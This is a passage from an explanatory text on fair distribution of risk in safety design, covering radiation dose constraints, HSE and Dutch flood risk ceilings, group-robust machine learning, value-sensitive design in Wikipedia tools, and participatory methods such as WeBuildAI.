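They see benefits and costs in a wider concept of safety and don't say which are greater. It can push developers to spell out which harms they have reduced and for whom. But if everything is a safety issue, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

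This is a good objection to calling every injustice a safety failure, but a much weaker one to asking who bears the harms that engineers already count. An airbag killing a child is a safety failure under even the narrowest definition, and reporting deaths by age adds no new harms to the list.

Wrongly blocked messages are a harder case because few people would call them injuries. A developer could still report how often a filter blocks harmless messages in each dialect, and describe this as a drawback of the safeguard without broadening the meaning of "safety".

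### What fairer rules cost

Fairer rules often take longer to agree on, and delay can be dangerous. Kunreuther and Slovic report that 81 applications to build hazardous-waste facilities in the 1980s resulted in only six facilities, largely because of local opposition. Waste with no new site still has to go somewhere, and the people who live near the old sites may have had no say either. Kunreuther and Slovic still favour letting any community refuse a facility, partly because governments that overrode local opposition often faced court cases and further delays.

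The harm from delay depends on the design people use in the meantime. Suppose the current design harms 150 people a year, and the possible replacements are design 1, which would harm 100, and design 2, which would harm 90. A year spent arguing about which is fairer would leave at least 50 more people harmed than adopting either one immediately, which is five times the difference between the two designs. It would be better to adopt one quickly and keep arguing, provided that engineers can still change it later.

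A rule that requires only equal risks has a stranger defect, because engineers could satisfy it by taking design 2 and raising group A's risk from 6 to 36 per 100,000, the same as group B's. The number of victims would rise from 90 to 360, and nobody in group B would be any safer. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making people equal by making some worse off without helping anyone else.

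Choosing design 1 over design 2 isn't levelling down, because the extra risk to group A makes group B much safer. NHTSA likewise accepted more risk for unbelted adults to protect children. Someone who wants to help the worst-off has no reason to level down, but someone who cares only about equality does.

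## Limits for each person and each group

Engineers who worry that a total hides an unfair distribution can limit the risk that any one person or group may bear, without requiring equal risks. They can discard every design that exceeds the limit and choose the one with the lowest total from the rest. Radiation protection has worked roughly this way since 1990, after more than a decade of relying on a total.

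### Collective dose and dose constraints

A nuclear plant can nearly always lower radiation doses a little further by spending more, so somebody has to decide when to stop. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, or ICRP, an independent body whose advice underlies most national rules, recommended cost-benefit analysis for this decision. The analysis needed a single figure for harm, and ICRP chose the collective dose, the average dose multiplied by the number of people exposed:

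$$S = N \times \bar{d} = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_N$$

Here $d_i$ is the dose to person $i$ in millisieverts (mSv), $\bar{d}$ is the average dose and $N$ is the number of people. For comparison, natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year. Radiation experts generally assume that, at low doses, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose. On that assumption, $S$ is proportional to the expected number of cancers, which makes it a safety total. The analyst looks for the level of protection that minimises

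$$X + \alpha S$$

where $X$ is the cost of the protection and $\alpha$ is the value in money of avoiding one unit of collective dose. One dose of 10 mSv counts the same as ten doses of 1 mSv.

Suppose a plant has to repair a valve in a radioactive room. Four experienced fitters could do the whole job, or managers could rotate 20 workers through the room. Rotation raises the collective dose, because every worker also receives radiation while walking in, finding the valve and walking out.

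| | Dose per worker | Collective dose | Added risk of fatal cancer per worker | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fitters | 30 mSv | 120 | 1 in 670 | 0.006 |
| 20 workers | 8 mSv | 160 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.008 |

(The doses are invented, and the risks assume a 5% chance of fatal cancer per 1,000 mSv, a common estimate.)

If the two plans cost about the same, cost-benefit analysis favours using the four fitters. A constraint of 10 mSv per worker rules out that plan before the comparison begins. Managers can then use 20 workers and accept an extra 0.002 expected deaths, or look for shielding or a remote tool that would bring the fitters' doses below 10 mSv.

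ICRP introduced dose constraints in 1990, warning that optimisation could create "a substantial inequity between one individual and another". About twelve years later, its chairman, Roger Clarke, explained in *The Evolution of the System of Radiological Protection* that ICRP had first suggested using a higher $\alpha$ for people with larger doses, because collective dose couldn't show how the individual doses were distributed. Almost nobody adopted the idea. Cho, Cantone and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical foundations of the system of radiological protection*, describe the restrictions on individual doses as a matter of justice, intended to keep anyone from bearing "an unfair burden of risk".

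A constraint is stricter than a dose limit. It covers a single source, and planners apply it before anyone enters the room. The dose limit covers a worker's combined dose from all regulated sources. ICRP recommends at most 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. Each of the four fitters could receive 30 mSv without exceeding that limit, provided they received no more than 70 mSv over the other four years.

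The numbers are fairly inconsistent. Clarke counted nearly 30 different values in ten ICRP reports, with six kinds of justification, including annual risk of death and multiples of natural radiation. He also admitted that people had not understood the constraint and that few had applied it.

People who live near a nuclear plant don't wear dosimeters as its workers do, so ICRP tells planners to estimate the dose to a "representative person" who stands for the more highly exposed members of the public, perhaps someone who eats a lot of fish caught downstream. The airbag tests, by contrast, used an average man to represent everyone.

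ICRP still considers collective dose useful for comparing ways to protect workers, but no longer considers it useful for decisions about large populations or long periods, where it can be misleading. Clarke proposed replacing the single figure with a table showing how many people receive each level of dose, and when.

### Temporary workers

The 20-worker plan meets the constraint, but it raises expected deaths by a third and exposes five times as many people. If all 20 are employees on similar terms, the plan spreads the risk, and anyone who favours equal risks should probably welcome it. If the plant hires 20 contractors so that its own staff can stay out of the room, the plan is burden shifting. The doses are the same in both cases, so both meet the constraint.

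A contractor may also do the same job at other plants. Four such repairs a year would add up to 32 mSv, even if each plant kept within its own constraint of 10 mSv. This total is below the annual maximum of 50 mSv. The contractor would pass the five-year limit of 100 mSv early in the fourth year, but the limit would only prevent further exposure if somebody was adding up the doses.

ICRP's *The Optimisation of Radiological Protection* (2005), a consultation draft, said that itinerant workers and contractors were still a concern because several organisations share responsibility for them. In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP asks employers and plant operators to cooperate and take account of earlier doses. A record that follows the worker from plant to plant lets them add up those doses, but it doesn't change who does the jobs with the highest exposure. A contractor who reaches the dose limit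 may lose work while the plant hires somebody else.

According to the 2005 draft, only about 0.3% of monitored nuclear workers received more than 20 mSv a year, and their number had fallen clearly over the previous five to ten years. Among workers exposed to natural radiation, for example in mines, about 2% received more than 20 mSv a year.

### Ceilings on the risk of death

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies a similar structure to industrial dangers in general. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sorts risks by a person's annual chance of death:

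| Annual risk of death | HSE's approach |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
| In between | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The limit on risk to the public is lower because other people impose that risk on them. For risks in the middle range, HSE weighs costs against benefits, and in 2001 it valued preventing a death at about £1 million. It can also favour safety by requiring a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

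HSE concedes that the ceilings "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related jobs died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Deaths from domestic gas were rarer, at 1 in 1.5 million people a year. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, which put their tenants at greater risk. If 2% of the population lived in such homes and suffered half the deaths, their risk would be 25 times the average, or about 1 in 60,000. That is still a sixth of the ceiling for the public. HSE took enforcement action anyway, so it evidently didn't treat the ceiling as the only test of fairness.

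A limit on each person's risk also doesn't limit how many people share that risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a type of car whose technical failures cause 0.01 deaths a year when 1,000 are on the road. With 10 million on the road, there would be 100 deaths a year, though each driver's risk would be the same. HSE has a separate limit for disasters, under which an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years, but this wouldn't cover deaths spread across many crashes.

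The individual ceiling has much more influence in the Netherlands. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*, by ENW, a Dutch network of flood experts, explains the standard that took effect in 2017. Nobody behind the country's main flood defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood:

$$P \times m \times (1 - e) \le \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

$P$ is the annual probability of a flood, $m$ is the probability that a flood kills someone who is there, and $e$ is the fraction of residents who leave in time. In a small, deep polder (low-lying land surrounded by levees), $m$ can be as high as 0.1. If nobody can leave in time, $P$ must then be no more than 1 in 10,000. In a shallow polder where $m$ is 0.001, $P$ could be as high as 1 in 100.

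Planners separately calculate which flood probability minimises the cost of the levees plus the expected damage, with each death valued at €6.7 million. The standard is set by this result or the individual ceiling, whichever is stricter. Suppose 500 people live in a small, deep polder with no time to evacuate, and the annual chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000. A flood would kill 50 of them, so expected deaths are 0.05 a year. Reducing the chance to 1 in 10,000 would prevent 0.045 deaths a year, worth about €300,000. If the stronger levee cost €1 million a year, it would fail a cost-benefit test, leaving aside property damage. The individual ceiling would still require it, at about €22 million for each death prevented. The usual objection to such guarantees is that the money might well save more people elsewhere.

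The ceiling determined the standard for about a third of the 234 levee segments. Planners also accounted for the risk of especially large death tolls at six of them.

Even this "individual" risk relies on averages. In a large, deep polder where $P$ is 1 in 100, $m$ is 0.01 and 90% of residents leave in time, the formula gives exactly 1 in 100,000, but a bedridden person who can't leave faces a risk of 1 in 10,000. Planners also average $m$ over each neighbourhood, though the neighbourhood at most risk then sets the requirement for the levee. The standard gives no protection to people who live outside the levees.

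Reaching the standard takes decades. About 80% of the roughly 9 million people behind the main defences had the minimum level of protection in 2020, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*, and the share should reach about 82% by 2029. The government's deadline for giving everyone that level of protection is 2050.

### Limits on group risk in machine learning

A machine-learning developer seldom knows the risk to each person, so most proposals limit the average risk of each group instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggested that the risk to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else:

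$$\frac{r_p}{r_u} \le \frac{5}{4}$$

Here $r_p$ is the average risk to members of the protected group, defined by a feature such as race or gender, and $r_u$ is the average risk to others. The figure is adapted from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. Design 2 in the earlier two-group example has a ratio of six, so it would fail by a wide margin.

(The formula they printed is looser than the rule they describe, because it compares each group's contribution to total risk without dividing by the group's size. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, it would allow 11.25 times the risk per person.)

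One common way to train a model under such a limit is to add a penalty for breaking it. If $w_p$ and $w_u$ are the groups' shares of the population, the training program minimises

$$w_pr_p + w_ur_u + \lambda\,(r_p - 1.25\,r_u)$$

and raises $\lambda$ for as long as the ratio is too high. Collecting terms shows what happens to each group:

$$(w_p + \lambda)\,r_p + (w_u - 1.25\lambda)\,r_u$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to errors in the protected group and less to errors in the other group. If the other group makes up 90% of the population, the weight on its errors becomes negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.72, and making more errors for that group then improves the program's objective. This levelling down is most likely when the model can't easily do better for the protected group.

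The main alternative is to minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\text{minimise } \max(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_G)$$

Researchers call this group distributionally robust optimisation. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients who have had different combinations of medical tests, to keep the model from performing poorly for those with a rare combination.

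In a typical version, the program starts with equal weights for all groups and measures each group's loss. It then increases the weights of the groups with the highest losses, adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, and repeats. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.8. One standard rule multiplies each weight by $e^{\text{loss}}$ and then rescales them to add up to 1, which changes the weights from 0.5 each to about 0.35 and 0.65.

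These weights can't become negative, so the program never rewards harm to the better-off group. But it doesn't penalize that harm either, as long as the group's loss stays below that of the worst-off group.

### What the average loses

Protecting the worst-off group often lowers average accuracy only slightly. *MIFair* (2026) reports that accuracy fell slightly as its penalty for unfairness increased, and that the loss stayed limited even at the highest settings. In tests reported in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary training achieved moderate average accuracy but got almost every case wrong in the worst group. Training aimed at the worst group did substantially better for minorities. On one test, which involved predicting people's incomes, a modified version of this training had the highest accuracy both on average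 (71.5%) and in the worst group (61.3%).

These gains can shrink on new data. Every method tested in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), including worst-group training, was less fair on new data than on its training data. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that focusing on the worst group can make a model less accurate overall and doesn't guarantee smaller gaps between groups.

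*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes the drawbacks in more detail for a filter that detects toxic comments. It compares worst-group training with a simpler method that reweights the training examples. Both lowered the overall AUC by about 0.01. The filter became less likely to score a harmless comment that mentioned one of eight identities, such as being Black or white, above a toxic comment that didn't. But it also became more likely to score a toxic comment that mentioned an identity below a harmless one that didn't. It was no better at separating toxic from harmless comments about the same group. In effect, both methods lowered the scores of comments about these groups, so the filter wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones.

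The same tests measured calibration. If a filter is well calibrated, about 70% of the comments it scores at 0.7 are toxic. Worst-group training removed the differences in calibration between groups by making the scores unreliable for everyone. Even for comments outside a given group, the scores were off by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores for comments about Black and white people appear to have been no better calibrated than under ordinary training. A uniform error like this is probably easy to correct by rescaling all the scores. Reweighting left a harder problem because it roughly tripled the calibration gaps for these two groups.

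*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" in which developers achieve fairness by reducing accuracy for everyone. It therefore adds a no-harm condition, under which no group may face more risk than it did with the original model. This prevents levelling down, but it also favours whichever design came first. The condition forbids a switch from design 2 to design 1 because group A's risk would rise, and from design 1 to design 2 because group B's would. NHTSA could not have weakened airbags under such a rule, since it expected some unbelted adults to die as a result.

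### Naming and counting the groups

All of these methods require someone to specify the groups first. A single limit for "children" would have been too broad for airbags, which endangered infants but protected 12-year-olds. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains that worst-group training usually requires a group label for every training example, but that the model doesn't need the labels once it is in use.

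Testing whether a model meets the limit also takes a lot of data. Suppose its error rate is 10% for most people and 12.5% for a protected group, which is exactly the 5/4 ratio. A tester needs about 2,500 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 50 cases from the protected group, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 22%, so a developer could pass or fail by luck.

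It can be unclear which group is worst off. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compared models after giving each of four groups its own threshold. The group that most often came last did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected in a four-way tie. If a developer retrained the model to help the group that came last, a different group might well come last the next time. When the groups are this close, a large collective improvement is probably worth more than a change in which group comes last.

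Combining features makes the groups smaller still. Two genders, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three languages produce 120 combinations. At 2,500 cases each, a full test would need 300,000 cases, while a sample of 10,000 people would have an average of only 83 in each. But testing one feature at a time can miss a large difference. Here are invented error rates for four groups of equal size:

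| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| White | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The ratio is exactly 1 by race and exactly 1 by gender, yet Black women face three times the error rate of white women.

Some methods try to protect groups without naming them. The survey describes one that treats the cases a first model gets wrong as a stand-in for the worst-off group, then gives those cases more weight when training a second model. This can help people nobody thought to list, but the first model will also appear wrong wherever the label is wrong. With labels like those that penalised African American English, the second model could learn the annotators' mistakes more thoroughly. Another method protects every possible group above a minimum size, which leaves out the smallest groups.

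## Value-sensitive design and its limits

A limit on group risk protects only the groups that someone thought to name. Value-sensitive design is a method for finding out whom a system will affect and what they care about, before engineers commit to a design. Batya Friedman, who studies how people interact with computers, began developing it in the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which designers should repeat as they learn more.

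In a conceptual investigation, designers list the people a system will affect, work out how each might gain or lose, and define the values at stake, meaning the things a person or group considers important in life. Direct stakeholders use the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected without using it. In an empirical investigation, designers use interviews, surveys or experiments to learn how these people experience the technology. In a technical investigation, they study which mechanisms support or undermine the values, and develop better mechanisms. Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design* lists how to trade off competing values among the method's questions.

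A robotaxi's passengers are direct stakeholders. Its indirect stakeholders include cyclists, firefighters and children getting off a school bus. Designers who had listed those children would have had good reason to test how a rule against blocking buses works at a stopped school bus. But a later software update introduced Waymo's fault, so a single investigation at the start could easily have missed it.

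### From a value to a requirement

An engineer can't test a system for "fairness" until somebody defines it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes a three-level hierarchy in which designers turn each value into norms about what the system should do, then turn each norm into requirements that somebody can check. One of his examples, according to Delft Design for Values (2018), is chicken farming, where the value might be animal welfare, a norm might be that hens need enough room, and a requirement might be a minimum floor area per hen.

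A developer could do the same for a chatbot's safety filter:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness between speakers of different dialects |
| Norm | Writing in a dialect should not make the filter block a harmless message |
| Requirement | In each of five named dialects, the filter blocks harmless messages at no more than 5/4 of the rate for standard English |

Fairness doesn't determine the choice of those five dialects or the ratio of 5/4, and the requirement doesn't cover harmful messages that the filter misses. The developer has to choose all of this, but once the choices are written down, a speaker of a sixth dialect can see that the developer left hers out.

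The UK liver score went wrong when a norm was translated into a design requirement. The planners' norm was that livers should go to the patients who would gain the most years of life, but the formula counted only the first five years. Comparing the norm with the requirement might have made the problem for younger patients easier to spot.

A new design can sometimes serve values that seemed to conflict. Dutch engineers originally planned to close off the Oosterschelde, a tidal estuary, with a dam. According to Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, fishermen, water-sports enthusiasts and environmental groups objected that the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. The engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather. A count of flood deaths would have left out what the fishermen stood to lose. The barrier cost taxpayers considerably more than a dam would have.

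### Recruiting editors on Wikipedia

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, followed an algorithm from the first survey through to its effects on people. It was meant to help WikiProjects find new members. These are groups of volunteers who look after Wikipedia's articles on a subject such as medicine or military history. The number of projects had once reached about 2,157, but only 506 were active in July 2017. The algorithm involves a choice about who benefits, though it isn't a safety case, because nobody gets hurt if it suggests the wrong people.

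The researchers identified three stakeholders: project organisers, newcomers and Wikipedia as a whole. They posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. They relied on earlier research for the needs of newcomers and of Wikipedia. At the start, then, they consulted the people who would use the tool but not the newcomers it would sort and rank.

The stakeholders' interests conflicted in two ways. Organisers mostly wanted experienced editors, who could contribute quickly, but Wikipedia was losing inexperienced ones and needed to keep them. Some organisers also wanted to judge candidates only by their interest in the subject, although research suggested that people with personal connections to a project did well too. The organisers insisted that people, rather than software, send the invitations.

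Zhu and colleagues dropped any option that a group strongly opposed, such as automatic invitations. They favoured options that appealed to some people and that nobody else minded. Where preferences differed, they built several versions, ending up with four algorithms:

- one counted a candidate's recent edits to the project's articles
- one compared the subjects the candidate edited with the project's subject
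- one counted the candidate's messages to current members
- one looked for overlap between the articles that the candidate and current members had edited

They ranked inexperienced newcomers (5 to 99 edits) separately from experienced ones (100 to 999), because a single ranking might have put the inexperienced ones at the bottom.

After the first batch, organisers complained that some candidates were vandals, so the researchers removed anyone with a block, a ban or a warning. Over six months, the tool made 385 recommendations and organisers sent 100 invitations. The invitation rate was almost the same for experienced newcomers (34%) and inexperienced ones (32%).

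The benefits were much less equal. The researchers compared each newcomer's edits to the project's articles in the week before and the week after. These are the shares of their earlier activity that newcomers kept up:

| | Suitable, but received nothing | Invited by an organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced newcomers | 38% | 81% |
| Inexperienced newcomers | 18% | 19% |

Experienced newcomers who were invited did less than before, but far more than similar people who received no invitation. Inexperienced newcomers got no measurable benefit, and one wrote back that they couldn't find the project's page. Ranking the two groups separately had given them similar chances of an invitation, a kind of *ex ante* equity, but an invitation was of little use to people who didn't yet know their way around.

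Even the result for experienced newcomers may not be an effect of the invitations, because organisers chose whom to invite. Suppose invitations do nothing, and organisers simply picked the 34% of candidates who would have kept up 81% of their activity anyway. The experienced candidates they passed over kept up 33%. A group that received nothing should then have kept up

$$0.34 \times 81\% + 0.66 \times 33\% \approx 49\%$$

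The measured figure was 38% (95% confidence interval 21% to 56%), so selection alone could explain the difference. When the researchers themselves sent a standard invitation to randomly chosen candidates, it had no detectable effect.

### Wikipedia's edit-scoring system

Wikipedia also has a system called ORES, which since 2015 has estimated how likely each edit is to be damaging. Volunteers known as patrollers use tools built on ORES to decide which edits to check and perhaps undo. The editors whose work it flags may never have heard of it.

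Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed 16 people about the system, including its creator, Aaron Halfaker, who was also a co-author. They found five shared values:

- reducing the work of maintaining Wikipedia
- keeping human judgement as the final authority
- supporting different ways of working
- treating all kinds of editors well
- building trust in people and algorithms

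The interviewers expected stakeholder groups to disagree but found no obvious conflict between them, possibly because so few newcomers took part. Smith and colleagues say newcomers were especially hard to recruit. The least experienced editor in the study had made about 300 edits, which would count as "experienced" in the recruitment project.

The values also conflicted with each other. Halfaker had decided that ORES should ignore whether an editor had received warnings, because he didn't want it to judge people by their "rap sheets". He thought this nearly doubled the number of edits that volunteer patrollers had to review. The recruitment tool excluded people with warnings to save organisers time, so the burden fell on newcomers with a warning, some of whom may have made an honest mistake.

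ORES used the fact that an editor had no account when it scored edits. Soon after its launch, users complained that it was biased against unregistered editors. The developers checked this by rescoring edits as if unregistered people had made them, and the model flagged nearly all of them as damaging (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020). A different type of model could still tell good edits from bad ones, which gave the developers a way to reduce the problem. The designers would probably have missed this fault without the complaints. *ORES-Inspect* later presented a tool that helps editors look for such faults more systematically, by reviewing the system's apparent mistakes and comparing groups.

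ORES remained biased against unregistered editors. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) found that it flagged their edits 20 times as often as those of registered editors, although other editors undid them only 7.9 times as often. The researchers' own model lowered the ratio of flags to 9.5. Removing all information about the editor lowered it to 3.1, but also reduced the model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.84, the same as for ORES. Trokhymovych and colleagues preferred the more accurate version and took 7.9 as the fair ratio.

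That target still leaves innocent people unequally exposed. In the test data, editors had undone about 24% of unregistered edits and 3% of registered ones. Take 1,000 edits from each group, and suppose a model flags exactly as many as are damaging and is right about two thirds of the time:

| | Damaging | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of good edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | 240 | 240 | 80 | 10.5% (80 of 760) |
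| Registered | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1.0% (10 of 970) |

The ratio of flags is 8, very close to the target, and flags are equally reliable in both groups. But a good edit is about ten times as likely to be flagged if its author has no account. The norm "Unregistered editors should get fair treatment" fits either measure, so the designers have to decide which one to make the requirement.

The target may also contain some of the prejudice it is meant to correct, because it comes from patrollers' past decisions. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, compared edits whose ORES scores fell just below and just above the thresholds for a flag on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Such edits should be almost equally good, so a sudden jump in how often patrollers undo them is probably an effect of the flag. These are the results at the lowest threshold, "maybe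 damaging":

| Editor | Undone without a flag | Undone with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Registered, no profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with a profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, patrollers undid unregistered editors' edits about three times as often as registered editors' edits with similar scores. Flags narrowed this gap from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9, but only because patrollers undid many more edits by registered editors. They also undid more edits by unregistered editors. This could still be an improvement if the additional edits they undid were damaging, and at the higher thresholds a third person was slightly less likely to reverse a patroller's decision to undo an unregistered editor's edit.

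Among registered editors, the flags widened the gap between people with and without a profile page from 1.6 to 10.7 points. Comparing only registered and unregistered people would have suggested that the flags made treatment more equal, and would have missed that treatment became less equal for a group of mostly new editors.

### How many projects get this far

Few published projects complete the method. *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) reviewed 219 papers from 1996 to 2016. Only 17 developed a technology through all three investigations, and only four of those reported going back to an earlier investigation. The other 202 did not necessarily fail, because just over half came from related fields and didn't apply the method, and 63 only analysed particular values.

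Of the 17 complete projects, three described a specific way of identifying stakeholders, nine explicitly identified possible harms and benefits, and seven recognised that values might conflict. If designers don't acknowledge a conflict, they are likely to settle it without saying who loses. Only one project had a structured procedure for resolving conflicts, "value dams and flows", which resembles the rule that Zhu and colleagues used.

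Winkler and Spiekermann called for more evaluation of long-term effects, but did not count how many projects measured effects on people afterwards. Even the recruitment study followed newcomers for only a week in its main analysis, and a month in a check that gave similar results. There is decent evidence that the method helps designers notice things, but much less evidence that it leaves the people on their lists better off.

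### Which values, and whose?

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value-sensitive design lacks an ethical theory to determine which values matter morally or which should take priority. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren have similarly argued that designers need explicit ethical commitments to justify their trade-offs. A survey can't provide that justification. In the earlier example of a million people, 90% might prefer design 2 simply because group A, which gains from it, makes up 90% of the population.

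Brey (2009) classifies the method as part of computer science rather than ethics, so perhaps it shouldn't have to supply a moral theory, and designers could bring their own. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) recommends drawing on several theories, since each encourages people to see a technology differently. This is a good way to find values that a single theory would miss, but using several theories doesn't rank those values. Harsanyi's impartial chooser would still pick design 2, while someone who gives priority to the worst-off would pick design 1.

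Zhu and colleagues answer that designers can make progress without knowing what a perfectly just arrangement would look like. This is convincing when a change helps one group and does little harm to anyone else. It helps less when the groups' interests directly conflict, and dropping every option that a group strongly opposes can make matters worse. If group A vetoed design 1 and group B vetoed design 2, everyone would keep the existing system, even if it was worse than both designs.

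Other critics thought designers were deciding in advance what people cared about. Friedman and her colleagues had published a list of widely shared values, including privacy, autonomy, trust and calmness. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche argued in 2009 for discovering values through people's own experience. Three years later Alan Borning, who had helped write the method's founding account, made a related argument with Michael Muller. Smith and colleagues report that the two wanted researchers to say who holds each value and in what setting, and to give the community more of a voice.

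The Wikipedia studies took this advice, and Smith and colleagues also posted a draft of their findings for editors to comment on. The interviews revealed concerns specific to Wikipedia, such as support for different ways of working. But designers who start from interviews will hear mostly from people who are easy to reach. A list drawn from theory is at least a reminder to ask about those who didn't reply, so it makes sense to use both interviews and a list.

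### Designers without the final say

Designers often don't control how others use their work, a problem that *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* discusses. ORES is an example. A volunteer built a bot for Spanish Wikipedia that automatically undid any edit with a high enough ORES score, but set the threshold far too low. Smith and colleagues report that about three quarters of the edits it flagged as damaging were fine, that it ran for weeks, and that the community couldn't turn it off. Halfaker and Geiger say that an administrator quickly blocked it once editors agreed it should stop. Both accounts may be true if reaching that agreement took most of those weeks. A later bot does the same job with a higher threshold.

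Inside a company, the people who run stakeholder interviews may have no authority over budgets, release dates or whether to build the product. A designer using value-sensitive design would have listed the Kenyan workers who labelled text for ChatGPT's filter as stakeholders, and interviews would probably have brought up their low pay and lack of counselling. The designer could have recommended changes, but OpenAI and Sama set the terms of the contract.

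Outsiders can hold a company to written requirements if the company publishes them. Zhu and colleagues accept that companies and governments may deliberately hide how their algorithms make decisions, and think only legislation can solve that problem. Public pressure sometimes works too. Smith and colleagues describe a plan by the county, city and public schools of St Paul, Minnesota, to use pupils' data to predict which children were likely to become delinquent. Residents, who had not been consulted, feared bias against children of colour, and the authorities abandoned the plan after a public outcry.

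## Participatory methods and their limits

Residents of St Paul had no formal role in the plan to score their children, so they had to stop it through public outcry. Participatory methods aim to involve people earlier, while they can still help design, govern or reject a system.

Trade unions pioneered this approach to computing in Scandinavia. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with researchers, including the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, to help its members understand the planning and control systems that employers were installing. Unions then negotiated "data agreements", which required managers to tell workers about new systems in advance and let workers elect representatives to deal with these systems. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. In the 1980s, Nordic printing workers helped design page-layout software by trying out mock-ups.

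These workers belonged to strong unions, and their employers needed their cooperation. A welfare applicant or a pedestrian has no comparable bargaining power.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. Its eight rungs rank forms of participation by how much power they give people:

| Level | Rungs, from the bottom up | What people can do |
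|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation, therapy | Listen while officials try to win them over |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Learn about the plan, comment on it or advise, while officials decide |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate the plan, outvote or veto officials, or run the programme |

In consultation, people give their opinions, which officials may ignore. In shared design, which is closest to partnership on Arnstein's ladder of participation, people and officials work out the plan together. The power to refuse ranks higher on the ladder because it lets people reject a plan that officials still want.

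The ladder ranks how much power a group has, but a group with more power won't necessarily share risk more fairly. A neighbourhood with full control over where a waste dump goes could vote to put it in the next neighbourhood.

"Participation" in AI can mean almost any level of involvement. Delgado and colleagues found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) that projects described as participatory varied enormously and had no shared principles. Birhane and colleagues point out in *Power to the People?* (2022) that even abstaining can be a form of participation.

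### WeBuildAI: voting on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, collects surplus food and asks volunteers to drive it to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to choose a recipient for each donation. A nearby food pantry saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve a poorer neighbourhood. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff build an algorithm to make this choice.

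Each participant first compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation. Software then fitted a model to the participant's answers, which scored any recipient as

$$u = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the recipient's features, and $b_1$ to $b_k$ are the weights this participant seems to give them. If a volunteer kept choosing poorer recipients despite the longer drive, the software would give poverty a larger weight. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and they chose whichever version represented their views better.

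When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients and voted on the participant's behalf. The votes were combined by the Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher a model ranks it. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose three models rank pantry A first, B second and C last, while two models rank B first, C second and A last:

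| | Points from three models | Points from two models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pantry B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Pantry C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, although a majority would have chosen A. The Borda count can therefore favour a compromise that an ordinary vote would reject, but it doesn't guarantee one. If four models had ranked A first and only one had preferred B, A would have won by eight points to six.

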